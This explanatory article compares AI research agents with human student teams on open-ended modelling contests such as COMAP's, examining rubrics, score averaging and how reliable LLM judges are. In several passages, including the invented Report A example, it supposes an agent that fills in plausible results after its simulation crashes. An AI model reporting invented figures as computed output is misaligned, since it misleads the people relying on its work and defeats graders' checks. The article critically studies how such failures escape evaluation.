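# Comparing AI research agents with human expert teams on open-ended modelling tasks

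## Modelling contests, research agents and what is compared

Mathematical modelling means describing a real situation in equations or code and using the description to answer a question about it. For example, a planner might work out how many ambulances a city needs, or an ecologist might estimate how many wolves a park can support. The equations are not given, so the modeller first has to decide which quantities to include and how they depend on each other. These decisions are usually harder than the calculations that follow.

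University students have long practised open-ended modelling in contests, where small teams get a few days to answer a practical question and write up their answer. Since 2025, several research groups have given the same kind of problem to AI systems and compared the results with student teams' work. The groups' conclusions conflict, partly because of the contests themselves.

### The forestry problem

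The non-profit Consortium for Mathematics and Its Applications (COMAP) runs the Interdisciplinary Contest in Modeling (ICM). Teams that chose its *2022 ICM Problem E* (2022), "Forestry for Carbon Sequestration", had to advise forest managers on whether and when to cut down trees. Growing trees take carbon dioxide out of the air. Wood products such as tables and roof beams hold that carbon for as long as they last, and young trees grow in the cleared space. Harvesting a forest can therefore store more carbon over time than leaving it alone, but cutting too much stores less.

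COMAP required each team to build two models. The carbon model estimates how much carbon dioxide a forest and its products take up and finds the management plan that stores the most. The decision model weighs carbon against the other reasons people value forests, such as biodiversity, recreation and culture. Each team then had to apply both models to various forests, pick one where harvesting made sense and calculate how much carbon dioxide that forest and its products would store over 100 years. Finally, it had to plan a change to a harvest cycle ten years longer than current practice, and write a newspaper article to persuade local people that cutting some of their trees was the right decision.

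The problem statement names no forest and contains no data. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much then hangs on the team's assumptions. Suppose a newly planted hectare holds 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide after 50 years and, because growth slows, 150 tonnes after 100 years. If the managers never cut it, the answer for year 100 is 150 tonnes. If they cut and replant at year 50, the new trees hold 100 tonnes by year 100. Of the 100 tonnes they felled, say 70 went into wood products and the rest returned to the air. Write *s* for the share of the product carbon that survives the next 50 years. The total is then

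100 + 70*s* tonnes,

which beats 150 only if *s* is above about 0.71. A team that expects the wood to become beams and furniture might defend *s* = 0.8, get 156 tonnes and recommend harvesting. A team that expects more paper and pallets might defend *s* = 0.5, get 135 tonnes and recommend leaving the forest alone. Both have done the arithmetic correctly.

This toy version also leaves out soil carbon and fire, and it does not yet include the decision model. For that model, a team must decide how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a nesting site or a footpath is worth, which it cannot determine by measurement.

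The choice of method is open as well. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench*, point out that the same situation may be modelled as a time series, an optimisation, a dynamical system, a graph or a multi-criteria ranking, and that a team can defend any of these if it states its assumptions and its computation is credible. Even the best teams can disagree on basic conclusions. Wu and colleagues collected eleven papers that had won the contest's top award for a 2024 problem on whether momentum exists in tennis. Ten concluded that the data supported momentum, and one concluded that the data did not.

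An open-ended modelling task is a real-world question with no single correct answer. The solver must choose assumptions, build a model, compute results and defend a recommendation. Answers can still be wrong; for example, a report in which the wood products contain more carbon than the felled trees did is wrong under any assumptions.

### The contests and their judges

COMAP runs two undergraduate contests at the same time. The Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM) has problems A to C, and the Interdisciplinary Contest in Modeling (ICM) has problems D to F. Under COMAP's *Contest Rules, Registration and Instructions* for 2026, teams of up to three students from one school had 99 hours, from Thursday afternoon to Monday evening, to solve one problem of their choice. Students could use any book, website, dataset or software, including AI tools if they disclosed them, but could not ask anyone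 outside the team for help, not even their advisor.

The team hands in a single PDF of at most 25 pages, including any code or appendices. COMAP tells teams not to send programs or data files, because the judges will not use them. There is no pass mark, and a partial solution is acceptable. The judges mainly assess the team's reasoning and choice of methods, and they give considerable weight to the one-page summary at the front.

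Judges also assess the human teams' papers by reading them. They can spot an implausible growth curve in a forestry paper, but they cannot rerun the simulation behind it. An award is therefore good evidence that experienced readers found a paper convincing, but weaker evidence that every number in it is right.

Judging proceeds in rounds. In triage, at least two people read each paper and sort the entries into batches. A screening round covers papers whose level is still unclear. Experienced judges, some from mathematics and some from the problem's own field, then choose the top papers in a final round. In 1996, COMAP made this process a contest problem by asking MCM teams to design a scheme for picking the winners. In its example, eight judges must find three winners among 100 papers, all from the best six, with as little reading as possible. COMAP warned that one judge might average 70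 points and another 80 on the same papers. It also told teams to assume a true ranking on which all judges would agree. That assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but there may be no such ranking for two good forestry papers with opposite recommendations.

In 2026, 32,213 teams with 93,977 students took part in the MCM/ICM (COMAP, *2026 MCM/ICM Results Are In*, 2026). The breakdown below comes from COMAP's 2026 results for three problems: supplying a Moon colony (*2026 MCM Problem B Results*), managing a sports team (*2026 ICM Problem D Results*) and shading buildings from the sun (*2026 ICM Problem E Results*).

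| Award level, 2026 | Problem B | Problem D | Problem E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding Winner | 6 (<1%) | 3 (<1%) | 3 (<1%) |
| Finalist | 120 (2%) | 30 (2%) | 26 (2%) |
| Meritorious Winner | 329 (6%) | 119 (6%) | 117 (7%) |
| Honorable Mention | 1,206 (23%) | 397 (22%) | 392 (24%) |
| Successful Participant | 3,446 (66%) | 1,262 (68%) | 1,086 (66%) |
| Unsuccessful, disqualified or not judged | 87 (2%) | 24 (1%) | 25 (2%) |
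| All teams | 5,194 | 1,835 | 1,649 |

COMAP's *2026 ICM Problem F Results* (2026) give almost the same proportions for the awards from Honorable Mention upwards. "Successful Participant" is the ordinary result, given to teams that made a real effort but whose reports had gaps or weaknesses. An Honorable Mention means an above-average attempt at all the requirements, and a Meritorious paper is excellent in many respects. Finalists reached the last round of judging, and the judges rated the best papers from that round Outstanding.

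Across all six problems, COMAP named 41 Outstanding teams in 2026, about one in 790. On problems B, D, E and F, 30% to 33% of teams earned at least an Honorable Mention. An "award-winning human paper" can therefore come from roughly the top third of teams or from the top 0.13%, and an AI system that beats the average paper in the first group may still lose to those in the second.

Some of the AI studies draw on China's own contests, the undergraduate CUMCM and the postgraduate PMCM, which also set open-ended problems.

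### From problem statement to finished report

A research agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as code execution and search, to carry a task through to a finished report. At each turn the model proposes an action as text, such as a script to run, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The language model is called the backbone model, and the software, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory and sequence of steps, is called the harness.

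MM-Agent, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Agent*, built for MCM and ICM problems, works in four phases:

1. **Analysis.** The agent reads the problem, splits it into subtasks and works out which of them depend on others. It split the tennis problem into measuring momentum, telling momentum from chance, predicting it and checking whether the model carries over to other settings.
2. **Modelling.** For each subtask the agent searches a library of about 98 methods, from linear programming to ant colony optimisation. A method's rank depends on how closely its description matches the subtask, and on how closely the description of its parent family does. One prompt drafts a model from the best matches, another criticises the draft, and the agent revises it for a fixed number of rounds.
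3. **Solving.** The agent writes code for the model and runs it. If the code fails, the agent uses the last error message to repair it, up to a set number of attempts.
4. **Reporting.** The agent assembles the stored models and results into a report with the usual contest sections, from abstract to conclusion.

With GPT-4o as the backbone model, a run took about 15 minutes and cost $0.88 on average. One limit of the solving phase is that a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. For policy problems, the agent may skip the code and go straight to recommendations.

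*ModelingAgent* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2025) bases its system more directly on a contest team and uses the forestry problem as its illustration. One agent proposes ideas, one looks for data, one builds and runs the model, and one writes the report. All four share a memory. A critic module, acting as the team's mentor, scores several candidate solutions at a time. The system drops the weakest, replaces them with new ones and refines the rest. A separate data agent makes sense for a problem like forestry, where a team without real growth figures would have to invent them.

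Graders score each report on a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the report justifies its assumptions. Reading dozens of long reports is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores reports by the rubric. They usually also compare the new agent's scores with those of one or more baseline agents, which are existing agents or simple prompts, such as a single request to GPT-4o to write the whole report. The human reports in the comparison are papers by student teams.

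None of these scores quite measures soundness. A report is sound if its model fits the problem, its code runs, its numbers come from that code and its conclusions follow from the numbers. A forestry report could fail any of these tests and still read well. It might use a growth curve for a tropical plantation when the forest is in Finland. Its 100-year figure might have been generated by the language model that wrote the text, after the simulation crashed. Or it might recommend harvesting even though its own table shows that the uncut forest stores more carbon. A careful reader may notice the wrong growth curve and should notice that the table contradicts the recommendation, but can't detect a plausible invented figure from the report alone.

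### Four studies, four verdicts

Four studies supply most of the evidence on how agents compare with human teams.

- Liu and colleagues report that MM-Agent scored 11.88% higher than award-winning human papers, in a test on 32 problems from MM-Bench, their collection of 111 MCM and ICM problems.
- Qian and colleagues report that ModelingAgent still trails award-winning papers by around 10% on ModelingBench, a set of 68 problems from COMAP's contests and a related international one, some of them for school pupils.
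- A different group, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, graded AI reports on 97 problems from the postgraduate PMCM stage by stage, and found near-expert understanding of the problem but scores of only 2 to 3 out of 10 for code and for the analysis of results.
- Wu and colleagues scored only the numerical answers to 18 CUMCM and MCM problems, in a benchmark called TB-MathModel, and the best agents reached 64.58% and 63.11% of a reference built from top student papers.

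All four could be right, because they mostly measure different things. In TB-MathModel, the agent returns a file of numbers, and a program checks how close they come to the values in the human papers and whether they obey the problem's constraints. No one reads a report. A score of 65% there is an average closeness, so an agent with that score could still write a report that a contest judge would prefer to the students'.

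The age of the models also affects the comparison. MM-Agent's main result dates from May 2025, when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were current. The top TB-MathModel scores belong to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are far stronger. The PMCM study used models from between these two generations, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so its low marks for code should not be taken to describe agents at the end of 2026.

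Model age cannot fully explain the difference in results, though. The PMCM researchers produced their reports with a procedure taken from MM-Agent and translated into Chinese, and several of their backbone models were newer than GPT-4o. Much the same procedure therefore appears better than human teams in one study and weak at execution in the other. The postgraduate problems may be harder, but the scoring also differed. The PMCM graders checked each report against criteria written for that problem, while MM-Agent's graders used the same four general qualities for every problem.

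The sharpest conflict is between MM-Agent and ModelingAgent, which both appeared in May 2025. Both papers took problems from COMAP's contests, used LLM judges on finished reports and included GPT-4o among their backbone models, yet one puts its agent ahead of the students and the other puts its agent behind them. The two studies used different agents, rubrics, problems and human papers, and any of these differences could move a score by 10%.

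## The rubrics used to grade reports

MM-Bench, ModelingBench and the PMCM study each use a different rubric. The shortest has eight items, which apply to every problem, and the longest has around a hundred for a single problem. Two graders who agree on a report's strengths and weaknesses could still give it different scores if only one of their rubrics awards points for working code.

### What earns points

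MM-Bench has the most general rubric. Its graders score a report from 1 to 10 on four dimensions, each with two items.

| Dimension | Items | A typical question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis evaluation | Problem definition and goals; scope and coverage | Do all the subtasks support the final goal? |
| Modelling rigorousness | Assumptions; rationality | Does the model's structure reflect the real problem? |
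| Practicality and scientificity | Practicality; scientificity | Can the model solve the actual problem? |
| Result and bias analysis | Result analysis; bias analysis | Does the report identify and correct likely biases? |

In the MM-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues describe the scale in words. For assumptions, a 1 or 2 means "completely unreasonable", a 5 or 6 means average and a 9 or 10 means "very reasonable". The wording is the same whether the problem is about a forest or a tennis match. No question concerns the code, so a crashed program lowers a report's score only if results are visibly missing.

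ModelingJudge, the grading system that Qian and colleagues built for ModelingBench, produces six scores, which they report on a scale from 0 to 100:

- structural coherency: whether the report is clearly organised and has the expected sections
- solution completeness: whether it answers every part of the problem
- groundedness of modelling: whether the mathematics is rigorous and suits the real situation
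- groundedness of data: whether the data are authentic, sufficient and relevant
- groundedness of analysis: whether the reasoning is correct and explains what the results mean
- innovativeness: whether the approach is original and could be useful

A single LLM judge scores structure and completeness. For each of the other four qualities, the LLM grades the report in four roles: a modelling expert, a data analyst and two specialists relevant to the problem. For the forestry problem, one specialist is an environmental scientist, who considers issues like biodiversity and soil health. Each simulated expert scores five sub-items from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. For data, the sub-items are quality, processing, statistical analysis, integration with the model, and validation. A report that relies on one unreliable source gets 0.25 for data quality, while a report with several verified sources and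 full coverage gets 1.

The prompts also cap some scores. A report that never validates its model can get at most 0.50 for modelling and 0.50 for data, and one that uses only standard methods can get at most 0.25 for innovativeness. The judge is also told that most solutions should score between 0.25 and 0.50. The actual scores were much higher. ModelingAgent, running on DeepSeek-Chat, averaged 0.92 for groundedness of modelling, which is possible only if at most about 16% of the individual scores were 0.50 or lower. Either nearly all of those reports validated their models, or the judge often ignored the cap.

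The PMCM study uses criteria written for each problem. A language model first splits the problem into subtasks, and experts correct the split until it covers everything the problem requires. Liu and colleagues then grade every subtask at seven stages: problem identification, problem formulation, assumption development, model construction, model solving, code implementation and result analysis. Each stage has three to five criteria, whose points add up to 100. A language model drafts the criteria, which must use the subtask's vocabulary and explain what separates a high score from a medium or low one, with numerical thresholds where possible. The drafting prompt bans vague criteria such as "whether the goal is clear", which is almost exactly what MM-Bench's graders assess.

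One PMCM problem is to track manoeuvring targets by radar. Each radar reports a target's distance, compass direction and angle above the horizon. In the first of four subtasks, the solver has to convert these readings into positions on one shared map, state how uncertain each position is, line up readings from different times and mark outliers.

One problem formulation criterion is whether the solution accounts for the difference between the problem's angle convention and the one used by standard mathematical functions. Suppose the problem measures angles clockwise from north, and a target is 10 km away at 90 degrees, which is due east. Textbook formulas measure angles anticlockwise from east, so a solver who enters 90 degrees will place the target 10 km to the north. One result analysis criterion is whether the report checks that its stated uncertainties are plausible. If a report gives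 a typical error of 50 metres, but readings of a steadily moving target scatter by 300 metres, the stated error is too small. A grader using MM-Bench's rubric might notice either mistake, but none of the rubric's questions would prompt the grader to check for it.

Four subtasks and seven stages make 28 combinations, so this one problem has between 84 and 140 criteria. The judge must cite the report for every score and treat anything the report does not state as missing. This rule makes the code scores hard to interpret, because the judge does not run any programs. The judge's comments mentioned a lack of usable code in 58% to 89% of the subtasks with low code scores, depending on the backbone model. In some of these cases the program may have failed, and in others the agent may have left working code out of the report.

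### Where the criteria come from

Liu and colleagues state that MM-Bench follows official evaluation standards, citing COMAP's 2025 contest rules, but its rubric matches those standards only loosely. For example, the rubric has no item for the one-page summary, which matters a lot to COMAP's judges. Past contest winners scored some reports for the study, but the paper does not describe any role for them in writing the rubric.

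Qian and colleagues adapted their grading dimensions from COMAP's judging commentaries, in which judges explain after a contest what distinguished the best papers. They call ModelingJudge an "expert-in-the-loop" system, although a language model plays every expert role. Their 12 human volunteers only ranked solutions and guessed which ones people had written.

Judges' commentary is hard to turn into points on a rubric. *The Judges' Commentary* (2017) comes from the International Mathematical Modeling Challenge (IMMC), a contest for school students that supplied two of ModelingBench's problems. Teams had to choose the best place for a meeting of people from around the world. The judges praised clear writing, well-explained assumptions and a frank account of the model's limitations, and both MM-Bench and ModelingJudge have items for at least some of these. But the judges also told teams to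 begin with the simplest mathematics that solves the problem, and praised one paper for describing a good model without complicated formulae.

That paper might score low on innovativeness under ModelingJudge, which caps the score at 0.25 for a report that uses only standard methods. In MM-Bench, four of the twelve practicality questions are about whether the approach is novel or goes beyond standard techniques. Both rubrics could therefore favour an agent that uses many advanced methods over a team that solves the problem simply.

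The PMCM researchers took their seven stages from modelling textbooks and cite no official judging criteria. Their experts had a larger role, correcting the subtasks, refining the drafting prompts and verifying the criteria. The workload must have been heavy, since the 97 problems would have between about 8,000 and 14,000 criteria if the other problems also split into four subtasks. The paper mentions three annotators, all mathematics students with modelling medals. They can judge whether a criterion makes mathematical sense, but they may not know enough about radar to notice that an important one is missing.

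Some of the AI systems were also given advance information about what the graders would look for. Qian and colleagues gave their baseline agents a list of requirements that closely matches ModelingJudge's six scores, and ModelingAgent's critic module uses criteria from the same kind of judging commentary. In the PMCM study, the agents worked from the same list of subtasks as the graders. Student teams can read old judging commentaries, but they wrote their papers for contest judges and never saw these rubrics. The agents therefore probably have some advantage when their reports are compared with the students' papers.

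### Combining the scores

All three studies combine their scores into one number for each report. MM-Bench's overall score is the mean of its four dimensions, and ModelingJudge's is the mean of its six scores. The PMCM researchers combine the criteria within each subtask and then combine the subtasks. With such averages, good work in one part of a report can make up for a failure in another.

The invented scores below show the effect for two forestry reports. Report A is well written, but its simulation crashed and the agent filled in plausible results. Report B is plainer, and its code works.

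| Stage | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 9.5 | 7 |
| Problem formulation | 9 | 7 |
| Assumption development | 9 | 7 |
| Model construction | 9 | 7 |
| Model solving | 7 | 7 |
| Code implementation | 1 | 7 |
| Result analysis | 7 | 7 |
| **Mean** | **7.4** | **7.0** |
| **Score with a minimum of 4 per stage** | **4.0** | **7.0** |

Report A has the higher plain mean. The last row caps the whole report's score at 4 if any stage scores below 4, and under that rule report B scores much higher. The second rule is closer to a test of soundness, because good writing cannot make up for numbers that never came from the model.

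The published PMCM scores include a real example of this. In one subtask of a medical report on how swelling develops in patients, the code scored 2 out of 10 while the other six stages scored between 8.9 and 10, giving a mean of 8.4 across all seven. Liu and colleagues write that strengths elsewhere cannot offset a weak stage in their framework. That is true when the stage scores are listed separately, but a reader who sees only the average cannot tell that one stage scored so low.

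ModelingJudge's caps work a little like a minimum, but each cap affects only one of the six scores. If a report would earn 90 on every score but contains no validation, the caps reduce modelling and data to 50 each and innovativeness to 25. Its average is still 66, slightly higher than the best average of any baseline agent in the study.

A strict minimum also has a drawback, because one grading mistake can cause a good report to fail. The risk is greatest for code, where a judge who only reads the report may confuse a missing program with a broken one. A study that sets a minimum for code should therefore run the code.

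The choice of weights can change which side scores higher. ModelingJudge's average gives structure and completeness together a third of the weight. With all six scores, the award-winning human papers average 84.6 and ModelingAgent with DeepSeek-Chat averages 82.4. Without structure and completeness, the human papers average 78.2 and the agent 79.5. Dropping completeness would be hard to justify, since contest judges care whether a team answered the whole question. But a lead this small that depends on the weights is weak evidence of who builds better models.

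### Why MM-Bench's scores bunch together

The PMCM researchers also graded their AI reports with MM-Bench's rubric. While the problem-specific criteria spread the reports widely, most MM-Bench scores fell between about 6.5 and 8.5, even for reports with clear faults at particular stages. This narrow range makes it difficult to rank agents, because a gap of half a point may only reflect how a judge chose between a 7 and an 8, which MM-Bench describes with the same word.

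MM-Bench's results suggest that some dimensions contribute more to the bunching of scores than others. On the 2021 to 2024 problems, the average score for practicality and scientificity ranged only from 8.48, for GPT-4o without any agent software, to 9.06, for MM-Agent with DeepSeek-R1. Human papers averaged 8.79. This dimension therefore adds 2.1 to 2.3 points to every overall score but barely separates the systems. Modelling rigorousness ranged from 3.86 to 8.25 on the same problems, so general wording does not always produce similar scores. MM-Bench could separate reports better if it gave practicality and scientificity less weight.

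The scores could also be similar because the reports were about equally good. The PMCM researchers reject this explanation because their experts' scores agreed much more closely with scores from the specific criteria than with those from MM-Bench's rubric.

The PMCM criteria are more specific than MM-Bench's, but there are also far more of them. The PMCM judge must also cite evidence and give no credit for anything unstated, while MM-Bench's prompts only ask for an objective and detailed evaluation. A strict judge might have spread the scores more widely even with MM-Bench's eight items. The study did not test that combination, so although it shows that the PMCM procedure as a whole separates reports better, it does not show how much of the improvement comes from more specific criteria.

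### General or specific criteria

The best argument for general criteria is that they leave room for approaches nobody expected. In the meeting-place problem, the IMMC judges saw some teams minimise jet lag alone, some weight several factors, and some start with a list of good host cities and eliminate them one by one. The judges also noted that a team could reduce the average burden on the travellers or protect the person with the worst journey. A grader who only has to decide whether the model suits the problem can give credit for any of these. A specific criterion such as "minimises average travel time" would penalise a team that had good reasons to protect the worst-off traveller.

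General rubrics also take less work to prepare. The same four MM-Bench prompts work for any contest problem, whereas the PMCM researchers need new criteria for each one. They acknowledge that their dependence on experts may limit the method's use where experts are scarce. Most of the extra work is in writing and checking the criteria, which an LLM judge can then apply easily.

Specific criteria are easier to check. Two graders who disagree about the angle convention in the radar problem can look at the formula, whereas they may have only their impressions to go on when judging whether a model is "reasonable". An agent's developers can also see from specific criteria what to repair.

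Rubrics work best when they describe a mistake to avoid and leave the method open. Many teams in the meeting-place problem used the distance between cities instead of travel time, so some recommended places such as the middle of Siberia. The criterion "accounts for realistic travel times" would catch this mistake whether a team used weights, elimination or something else.

The PMCM study also shows how specific criteria can go wrong. One report on predicting the properties of molecules used adaptive thresholds where the task called for fixed ones, and replaced the specified steps for selecting variables with other methods. Liu and colleagues call these alternatives individually reasonable, but the report got 0.5 out of 10 for model construction in one subtask, compared with 8.5 for modelling rigorousness under MM-Bench's rubric.

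The researchers defend the low score by saying that the problem specified the methods and the report never showed that its own methods were equivalent. If so, the score is fair, because a solver should follow explicit instructions. But contest problems usually leave the method open, and a language model drafted the subtasks and criteria. If the language model added a required method, the rubric would penalise solvers for making choices that an open-ended task should leave to them. Experts who check the criteria could guard against this by asking, for each one, whether a good solution could fail it.

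They might also do better to recheck the criteria after reading some solutions. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, studied 30 people who worked with AI agents on a total of 600 writing and visual design tasks. For each task, a language model drafted a list of pass-or-fail criteria. As the person edited or commented on the agent's work, the model turned those corrections into new criteria, which the person could change. The resulting rubrics caught 16.0% to 22.3% more failures than rubrics that language models or people wrote alone. Wang and colleagues explain that people often cannot list all their standards in advance but apply them consistently when they see a piece of work.

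The same may be true of modelling experts. Someone reading a draft rubric for the radar problem could easily overlook the angle convention, then notice the gap as soon as a report puts an eastern target in the north. Reading solutions that use unusual methods could also reveal criteria that are too narrow. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of the tasks in the study was a modelling report. Each rubric also reflected one person's standards, so some of the extra failures may be matters of taste. For a contest problem, several experts would need to agree on a new criterion before it counted against any report.

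## How reliable the graders are

A rubric gives useful scores only if different graders apply it in much the same way. Researchers test this by having two graders score the same reports and measuring how closely the scores match. The MM-Agent and PMCM studies both ran such tests on LLM judges. Their results range from 0.012 to 0.79 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement, and both figures are for MM-Bench's rubric. Part of the gap arises because the studies measured agreement differently.

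### Agreement in order and in value

Rank correlation measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the reports. To calculate it, researchers convert each grader's scores to ranks and take the ordinary correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite order. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, graders with a rank correlation of 0.48 agree on which of two reports is better about two times in three, and graders with 0.79 agree about four times in five.

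Two graders can have a rank correlation of 1 and still disagree about how good every report is. For example, if one gives three forestry reports 4, 5 and 6, and the other gives them 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1 because both put the reports in the same order.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) takes the values into account as well. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the reports, as opposed to differences between graders and random error. In the PMCM study, Liu and colleagues use a version called ICC(2,1), which suits a design where every grader scores every report. It treats the graders as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how reliable a single grader's score is. For *n* reports and *k* graders, the formula is

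ICC(2,1) = (*R* − *E*) / (*R* + (*k* − 1)*E* + (*k*/*n*)(*C* − *E*)).

Here *R* is the variance of the reports' average scores, multiplied by *k*. *C* is the variance of the graders' average scores, multiplied by *n*. *E* is the variation that remains after allowing for both.

In the forestry example, the reports' averages are 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. Their variance is 1, so *R* = 2. The graders' averages are 5 and 8, with a variance of 4.5, so *C* = 13.5. The second grader always gives exactly 3 points more than the first, which leaves no unexplained variation, and *E* = 0. The ICC is therefore

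2 / (2 + 0 + (2/3) × 13.5) = 2/11 ≈ 0.18.

When two graders differ only by a constant offset *d*, the formula simplifies to *s*² / (*s*² + *d*²/2), where *s* is the standard deviation of either grader's scores. The ICC would rise to 0.67 if the second grader scored each report only 1 point higher, or if the offset stayed at 3 but the scores varied more, with 1, 4 and 7 from one grader and 4, 7 and 10 from the other. A low ICC can therefore mean that the graders rank the reports differently, that one grader is stricter, or that the reports are so similar that their scores vary little.

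If one judge grades every agent, an offset adds the same amount to each score and doesn't change the ranking. An offset does matter when researchers interpret a score on its own, as in the PMCM finding that agents get 2 to 3 out of 10 for code. It would also matter if one judge graded the agents and another graded the students.

### Human and LLM scores on MM-Bench

Liu and colleagues' MM-Agent paper reports rank correlations between two human raters, and between human raters and the LLM judge. The human raters and the LLM judge all used MM-Bench's rubric.

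| Dimension | Two human raters | LLM judge and human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis evaluation | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Modelling rigorousness | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Practicality and scientificity | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Result and bias analysis | 0.76 | 0.57 |

On practicality, the judge agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Its agreement with them was clearly lower on analysis evaluation and on result and bias analysis. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the subjectivity of judging explanations. But the two human raters' agreement with each other was 0.75 and 0.76 on these dimensions, so they did not find them especially subjective. It seems more likely that GPT-4o, the model behind the judge, responds to different features of a report than people do.

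Modelling rigorousness shows the opposite pattern, with the LLM judge matching a human rater better than the two human raters matched each other. This dimension covers the assumptions and whether the model fits the problem, so it is the part of MM-Bench closest to soundness. It is also where the two human raters agreed least. The judge's scores may be less erratic than a second person's, or they may happen to reflect one rater's taste. With only two human raters, it is hard to tell which.

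The sample was also small. Liu and colleagues do not state how many reports they used, but all were on problems from the 2025 contest, for which COMAP set six. If the raters scored one report per problem from each of the four agents in the study's human evaluation, there would be 24 reports, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.51 would run from roughly 0.13 to 0.76. The true interval would be wider, because reports on the same problem are not independent. Most of the differences in the table could therefore be due to chance.

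The human raters scored the agents' reports but not the students' papers, so even perfect agreement between the raters and GPT-4o would not show that GPT-4o scores both groups by the same standard.

### Testing the PMCM contrast

The PMCM study's comparison looks much more decisive. Liu and colleagues had their three student medallists score AI reports, then compared those scores with an LLM judge's under two rubrics. The ICC between judge and experts was 0.673 with the study's own problem-specific criteria and 0.012 with MM-Bench's rubric. Taken literally, this means that real differences between reports accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores with the first rubric and almost none with the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that their criteria capture modelling quality far more faithfully.

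The test favoured the new rubric, though. The paper refers to the experts' "overall judgments", but the only scoring procedure it describes has them mark each subtask and stage against the new rubric's criteria. If those criteria gave 10 points for a usable program, for example, an expert and an LLM judge would both deduct those points from a report without one, and they would agree whether or not the missing program made the solution worse. MM-Bench's rubric has no question about code, so the scores of a judge using it would differ from theirs. The paper mentions only three recruited experts, so the people who scored the reports may also have helped to check the criteria.

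The choice of measure also worked against MM-Bench, because its scores run higher than the new rubric's. For three reports that Liu and colleagues discuss as examples, MM-Bench's four dimensions average 8.6, 9.3 and 9.3, while the new rubric's scores average 5.9, 5.0 and 7.2, a mean gap of about 3 points. The researchers picked these reports to show a contrast, so the gap across all reports is probably smaller.

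An offset between the two sets of scores could account for much of the drop in the ICC, but the two rubrics probably ranked the reports differently as well. As a rough calculation, suppose the experts' scores for whole reports have a standard deviation of 1, MM-Bench's have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the offset is 3 points. For a large set of reports, the ICC would be only about 0.10 even if the two sets of scores were perfectly correlated. An ICC of 0.012 would require a correlation of about 0.12, or lower if the offset were smaller.

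The PMCM and MM-Agent results may differ partly because the two tests used different criteria and measures of agreement. In MM-Agent's test, people and the judge both used MM-Bench's rubric, and their scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.79, which ignore any constant offset between graders. In the PMCM test, the judge used the same rubric but people used other criteria, and the ICC, which counts offsets as disagreement, was 0.012. Neither test shows whether the rubric measures what a good modeller would call quality. To test this, experts could rank the reports before seeing either rubric, and researchers could compare both sets of automatic scores with that ranking. Reporting a rank correlation beside the ICC would show whether a low ICC came from an offset or from a different order.

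The agreement of 0.673 is still useful evidence that an LLM can apply a detailed checklist much as trained students do. Agreement was also high within each of the seven stages, including code implementation, where a grader might need the most technical knowledge. But the judge and the experts all worked from the report, so they could agree on a score for code even if the code gives the wrong answer.

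### ModelingAgent's volunteers

Qian and colleagues checked ModelingJudge less directly, by asking people to rank solutions. They recruited 12 unpaid volunteers with backgrounds in computer science or mathematics, 60% of whom had experience of modelling contests. The volunteers read the parts of the solutions that set out the modelling, and they did three things:

- They chose the best three of seven solutions that ModelingAgent had written with different backbone models.
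- They chose the best three of four solutions to the same problem. One came from a top human team and three from GPT-4o, which had worked from a single prompt, with tools, or inside ModelingAgent.
- They guessed which of those four solutions a human team had written.

The published percentages for the rankings are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that there were 24 rankings, with each volunteer judging two problems. If so, ModelingAgent came first in 11 rankings and the human team in 10. Qian and colleagues note that ModelingAgent came first more often than the human experts, but switching one first-place vote from ModelingAgent to the human team would have reversed the order.

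They also treat the ranking of backbone models as support for ModelingJudge. QwQ-32B took half of the first places and had the second-highest average from the judge, and the two lowest-scoring models never came first. The match is weaker in the middle and at the top. DeepSeek-Chat had the judge's highest average but came first only once, while Gemini-2.0-Flash was fifth on the judge's scores and came first five times. The rank correlation between the judge's averages and the number of first places is about 0.52, which could easily arise by chance with only seven models.

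The volunteers cannot have read closely. The evaluation took about ten minutes, and two problems would have meant reading at least 20 different texts, which leaves about half a minute for each.

The volunteers also differed from the judge on the human papers. ModelingJudge gave the human papers an average of 84.6 and ModelingAgent with GPT-4o 73.1, while the volunteers ranked the two about equally. Some of this difference may be because the volunteers read only the modelling section. In the judge's scores, the human papers had their biggest leads on completeness and structure, which are hard to assess from that section alone. But the judge also scored the human papers 11 points higher for groundedness of modelling, which the volunteers should have been able to see, at least with more time.

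Qian and colleagues call the guessing task a Turing test and report that model-written solutions fooled the volunteers over 50% of the time. With four solutions to choose from, someone guessing at random would pick the human paper 25% of the time and be fooled 75% of the time. If the reported rate was only just above 50%, the volunteers found the human paper almost twice as often as chance. The result shows that people often mistook a model's work for a team's, but calling the two "indistinguishable" would require a rate close to 75%.

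Even at 75%, the test would measure whether graders can tell who wrote a report, not whether the report is correct. A forestry report with an invented 100-year carbon total can look like a student paper, since students can also give a wrong total. An agent might also write a correct report in a style that every volunteer recognises as a machine's. Graders would have to check the calculations to test correctness, and half a minute is too short for that.

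### Biases in LLM judges

Agreement between graders does not rule out bias, because two graders can make the same mistake. Several features of these studies could bias an LLM judge's scores.

GPT-4o graded the reports in the MM-Agent and ModelingAgent studies, and it was also one of the backbone models that wrote them. Its grades could therefore show self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to prefer text like its own. The published scores give little sign that GPT-4o favoured itself over other models. On the 2025 problems, Liu and colleagues found that it gave MM-Agent 8.92 with DeepSeek-R1 as the backbone and 8.38 with GPT-4o. In the ModelingAgent study, GPT-4o came fourth of seven by the judge's scores and also fourth by the volunteers' first-place votes.

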